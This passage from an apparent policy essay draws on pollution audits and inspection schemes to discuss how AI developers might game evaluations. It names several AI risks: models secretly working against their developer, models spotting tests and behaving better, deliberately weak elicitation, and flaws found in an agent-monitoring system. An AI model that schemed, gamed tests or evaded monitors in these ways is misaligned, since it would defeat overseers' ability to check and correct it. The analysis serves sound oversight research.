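- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20 per cent chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

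The more readings an auditor invents, the more likely it is that someone will repeat one of them. If each reading has an independent 20 per cent chance of being repeated, an auditor who invents five has a 67 per cent chance that someone will repeat at least one (1 − 0.8⁵).

Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit, often only just below. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using more honest firms. The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

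Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped separately. The package also relied on a quantity that a second person could measure a fortnight later, and on a regulator that punished bad readings. An overseer may need fewer auditors where a machine can take the reading, as automatic air monitors do in China.

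### Who examines AI developers

AI developers mostly choose their own examiners, as Gujarat's plants did. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes that a regulator or accreditation body choose them instead, or that a central fund pay them. It also recommends an oversight board to set standards for auditors, discipline those who break them and decide whether companies must change auditors regularly. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body, an "auditor of auditors". The model for both is the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. That board can investigate and fine auditors, but companies still choose and pay them.

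For advanced AI in general, Brundage and colleagues recommend starting with the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. Auditors at that level see more private information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole company as well as its models.

Gujarat's plants were legally required to have audits throughout, so a legal duty is not enough by itself. The value of Illinois' audit duty for large AI developers and California's 2026 laws on AI auditors will depend partly on who picks and pays the auditor and whether anyone repeats some of the auditor's work.

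The boldest promises so far have been voluntary. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the work well, but it has more to lose from offending Anthropic than an auditor assigned by a regulator would.

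The next dispute was about publication. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access.

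METR's terms were better than earlier reports had suggested. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees got company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what was removed. Even narrow redactions can matter a lot, as they did in METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

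OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named that company's first four assessors on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
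| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this access as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Zvi welcomes the work but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, wrote that he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why, given Altman's earlier pledge. The published terms support his complaint, though he is not a neutral witness.

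Examiners with limited access can still find faults. METR lists a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Outsiders would have learned less from a clean result, because there might have been faults where the examiners could not look.

Developers fear that evaluators with deeper access will carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that developers have discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded in one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets, but the first could discourage candid conversations and the second would worsen the shortage of experts.

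Expertise and time are already scarce. The outside team that investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Tests that nobody can prepare for

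An independent examiner who always runs the same test on the same date allows coaching and temporary improvements, such as the cleaner air in the United States on days when pollution monitors took readings. Bevan and Hood therefore want targets to be transparent in process and in retrospect, but not in real time. For example, drivers may know where the speed cameras are without knowing which ones are working.

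Surprise inspections don't always do better than scheduled ones, however. Suppose a plant saves 3 for each day that it leaves its smoke untreated, and pays a fine of 24 if an inspector measures untreated smoke. The result depends on how often the inspector comes:

| Frequency of inspection | If the plant knows the day | If the plant does not know the day |
|---|---|---|
| One day in six | It treats the smoke one day in six | It treats the smoke every day |
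| One day in ten | It treats the smoke one day in ten | It never treats the smoke |

If surprise inspections happen one day in six, the plant pays an average of 4 a day in fines for leaving its smoke untreated, which is more than the 3 it saves. If they happen one day in ten, the average fine is only 2.4 a day, so the plant leaves its smoke untreated every day. An overseer with only enough inspectors for one day in ten would have to raise the fine from 24 to more than 30 to deter the plant.

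AI evaluators who want to surprise a developer usually hide the content of the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a benchmark whose organisers run it privately and keep questions in reserve to replace used ones. Reserve questions can also be the second test that reveals score inflation.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can normally read the questions people send to it, so using a hidden test set even once could reveal it. MINT Research cites an arrangement in which, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It also describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute, so this kind of secrecy need not cause much delay.

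Hidden questions are most useful against developers that want a high score. A developer that wants a low score can still make little effort to draw out its model's abilities, and the model will do badly on hidden questions too. A model might also recognise an unfamiliar test by its style and behave better than usual. To counter that, an overseer would have to sample the model's ordinary work at random, which raises privacy problems for its users.

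Hidden tests can also be criticized as unfair, because people should be able to find out in advance what the law requires of them, especially if failure is expensive. A developer that could lose months of sales by failing a test it has never seen cannot plan for the result, and cannot easily check that the regulator gave its competitors an equally hard test. A hostile government could also abuse its discretion over what to test.

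Bevan and Hood think that randomness violates only a very extended version of the principle of transparency. School exams could be a model for combining randomness with transparency, because pupils know the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. The equivalent for AI evaluations would be to publish the abilities under test, the threshold, the permitted tools and the method of choosing questions, but not the questions themselves. This meets much of the transparency objection if the threshold is clear, but less of it if the standard uses words such as "many" or "hardened", because the developer then has to guess both the questions and what the rule means.

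Keeping a test secret can also hide its flaws. The engineers who found serious flaws in 82 coding problems were able to read them, but a developer that fails a hidden test cannot see the questions and so cannot show that the test was wrong. The overseer could publish each set of questions after use, but it would then have to keep writing new ones, and publishing questions about weapons would be unsafe. For audits in general, Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions.

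### Whether a wider set of poor measures helps

Hidden questions still test only what the overseer has decided to measure. To limit narrowing of effort, the overseer needs evidence about the neglected work as well. In the example of the multitask model, a reward of 0.5 for measured effort cut unmeasured effort from 0.67 to 0.33. Suppose the overseer finds a way to reward each unit of that second kind of effort too, at a rate s. The agent's second kind of effort is then:

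y = b/(1 + g) + (s − gr)/(1 − g²)

The second kind of effort stays at its original level if s = gr, which is 0.25 here. The overseer can therefore prevent its neglect with a second reward half the size of the first. The first kind of effort still rises, from 0.67 to 1.17. If the second kind is worth three times as much to the public as the first, public value rises from 2.67 to 3.17, whereas the single reward reduced it to 2.33.

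This calculation assumes the second reward goes to real work. If the overseer can count only the forms staff fill in about that work, staff may fill in more forms and still neglect the work. A wider set of poor measures helps if the easiest way to improve each one is to do the job it stands for.

Process measures, such as whether a nurse gave a drug on time, can record procedures that help no one, while outcome measures, such as deaths, can depend heavily on luck. A surgeon who does 100 operations with a death rate of 2 per cent expects two deaths, so one extra death raises her rate by half. Using both kinds of measure makes it harder to score well without doing the job well. For AI, incident reports measure outcomes and records of completed tests measure process, but a regulator cannot wait for catastrophes to happen before it acts.

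Collecting more statistics may also fail against someone who knows what the overseer is watching. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. An inquiry recommended monitoring deaths in doctors' practices with a method that, when applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have caught him at the time. He seems to have been able to stop killing when he had reason to think he was under suspicion, so he could probably have kept the number of deaths below a known threshold. The monitoring would also have put many innocent doctors under suspicion.

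Bevan and Hood would therefore add random visits and face-to-face scrutiny to the statistics. Research they cite found that inspectors of American and Australian nursing homes got a useful tip from a member of staff on almost every visit. In Bristol, where staff were distressed about the children's heart unit, a visit might have uncovered problems that were missing from the figures.

Such tips depend on staff being free to talk. METR has asked AI developers to allow private interviews, but Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo's researchers can speak to. Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Private interviews would bring in more tips, but an inspector would have to judge whether an unhappy employee was right.

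England has recently tried broadening the evidence it publishes about schools. Its inspectors used to give each school an overall grade of Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate. In 2023, a coroner found that an inspection had contributed to the suicide of a head teacher, Ruth Perry. The inspectors had judged her school Good in every area except leadership, but weaknesses in how it protected children made the overall grade Inadequate. The government dropped the overall grade for state schools in September 2024. In November 2025, inspectors began issuing report cards that grade several areas separately.

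With a report card, one weakness is less likely to obscure a school's other results, and the school has less to gain from concentrating on a single label. But parents may find it harder to compare schools, and the worst schools may face less pressure if people cannot easily see how they rank. Newspapers or estate agents could also combine the grades into a new ranking, and poor grades can still lead the government to intervene. It is too early to know whether schools game the report cards less.

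An overseer that wants better measures may have to ask the people it oversees, because they know the work best. In the model in *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), an agent prefers to reveal measures that pick out its most costly tasks and to conceal those that pick out its least costly ones. For example, a university might tell a government funder how many low-income students it enrols, but not how much money it expects from private donors. By the same logic, an AI developer would be more willing to share a measure that showed a safeguard was expensive than one that showed it was cheap.

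### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case brings different kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows a similar pattern. Its researchers will assess four claims about whether models secretly work against the company:

- Training did not encourage models to do this.
- Demanding tests do not provoke it.
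- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

How the claims in a safety case fit together matters as much as how strong each one is. Suppose a reader is 95 per cent confident in each of four independent claims. If the conclusion needs all four, the reader should be about 81 per cent confident in it (0.95⁴). If any one is enough, the figure is above 99.99 per cent. Unlike a table of test scores, a good safety case shows how the conclusion depends on the claims. The developer also has to explain why test results should carry over to real use, and teaching to the measure undermines that step.

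Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used safety cases, but these have sometimes failed. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A recent safety case for the Nimrod had missed the danger. An official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

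An AI developer that wants to release a model has a similar reason to start from the conclusion. An independent critic with the time and access to attack the argument would help, but this again raises the question of who chooses and pays the critic. Judging a long argument also takes more skill than checking whether a score is above a threshold, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

### Duties that do not wait for a bad result

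Duties that apply by default, or to every model above a certain size, remove a developer's reason to test weakly or not at all. Medicines regulation imposes such a duty by default, since a company cannot sell a new drug until it has convinced the regulator that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

The drawback of a default duty is that it also requires safeguards for safe models. Suppose one model in twenty is dangerous, and safeguards cost €10 million per model. Applying them to all twenty costs €200 million, including €190 million for models that don't need them. If tests reliably found the dangerous model, it would be much cheaper to require safeguards only for models the tests flag. If tests miss it half the time, a duty triggered by the test costs an average of €5 million in safeguards plus half the harm the model would do. Assuming the safeguards work, the default duty is then cheaper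 overall if the model's full harm would exceed €390 million.

Default duties make the most sense where tests are unreliable and the possible harm is very large. But they can favour large companies, which can afford safeguards more easily than a small competitor with a harmless model. A developer can ask for an exemption based on a test result, but this gives it a reason to choose an easy test.

Rules on elicitation can help prevent that. A regulator could require testers to use a version of the model without its usual restrictions, give it certain software tools and allow it a minimum number of attempts. The flat fee in Gujarat served a similar purpose by covering the cost of taking every reading, though the experiment cannot show how much the fee contributed.

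Developers can game effort requirements too. A developer required to make ten attempts can make ten poor ones, and a list of required tools may be out of date within months. An overseer could also check the developer's result by rewarding outside testers who get much better performance from the same model. This would give the developer a reason to test thoroughly first. But the testers would need access to a model that may be dangerous, and they might share what they learned.

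Developers may also be more willing to look for bad news if reporting it does not count against them. American aviation has worked partly on this principle since 1976. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they are reporting more of them, so the number of reports is a poor basis for a ranking.

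Without some protection, an AI developer that expects its incident log to be used as evidence against it has a reason to record less. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could report a danger and then do nothing about it. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", which would protect good-faith safety research and auditing without leaving a gap in liability. For example, a law might spare a developer any penalty for discovering a dangerous ability but still hold it responsible for releasing the model without safeguards. It would be harder to decide what to protect if the discovery showed that an earlier test had been careless.

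Protection for the company may not extend to its staff. The three researchers OpenAI fired had worked closely on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi, the ostensible reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outside examiners.

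### Lower stakes

The most direct way to reduce gaming is to attach weaker consequences to the result, but people may then ignore the result. In the 1850s, Florence Nightingale showed that soldiers in British barracks were dying at a much higher rate than civilians, and estimated that neglect killed 1,500 of them a year. Bevan and Hamblin recount that she kept reminding herself that "reports are not self executive". Scotland's hospital reports and Punjab's red flags for schools also had little effect. Removing the formal penalty does not always prevent gaming either, as Tanzania's school ranking showed.

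An overseer can also reduce the stakes at a cut-off, without reducing them overall, by making duties increase gradually with the score. Suppose a capability score of 50 or more brings duties that cost €100 million. A developer whose model would score 51 can save the whole amount by getting the score down to 49. If the cost of the duties instead rose by €2 million for each point, the same reduction would save only €4 million. But some safeguards cannot be introduced in small steps. For example, a company cannot usefully protect a model from theft by securing only half of the computers that hold it.

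Saeedi and Shourideh give a reason to be lenient about the worst results. In research and similar work, more effort can make both very good and very bad results more likely. Publishing every result exactly then penalises people for trying harder, and merging the lowest results into one grade encourages effort. Saeedi and Shourideh suggest that some delivery platforms, such as Instacart, may be doing this when they forgive low ratings. Searching a model for dangers may be similar, since a more thorough team will probably find more alarming results. But if a regulator merged the worst results, the public could not tell which developer's model was the most dangerous.

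Another option is to run a second test without consequences alongside the high-stakes one, like the national test that exposed inflated scores in Texas. A government institute could test every major model for information only and publish combined results for the industry. If these differed widely from the results developers reported, the official tests would need to be re-examined. Punishing a particular developer for the difference, however tempting, would give developers a reason to prepare for both tests.
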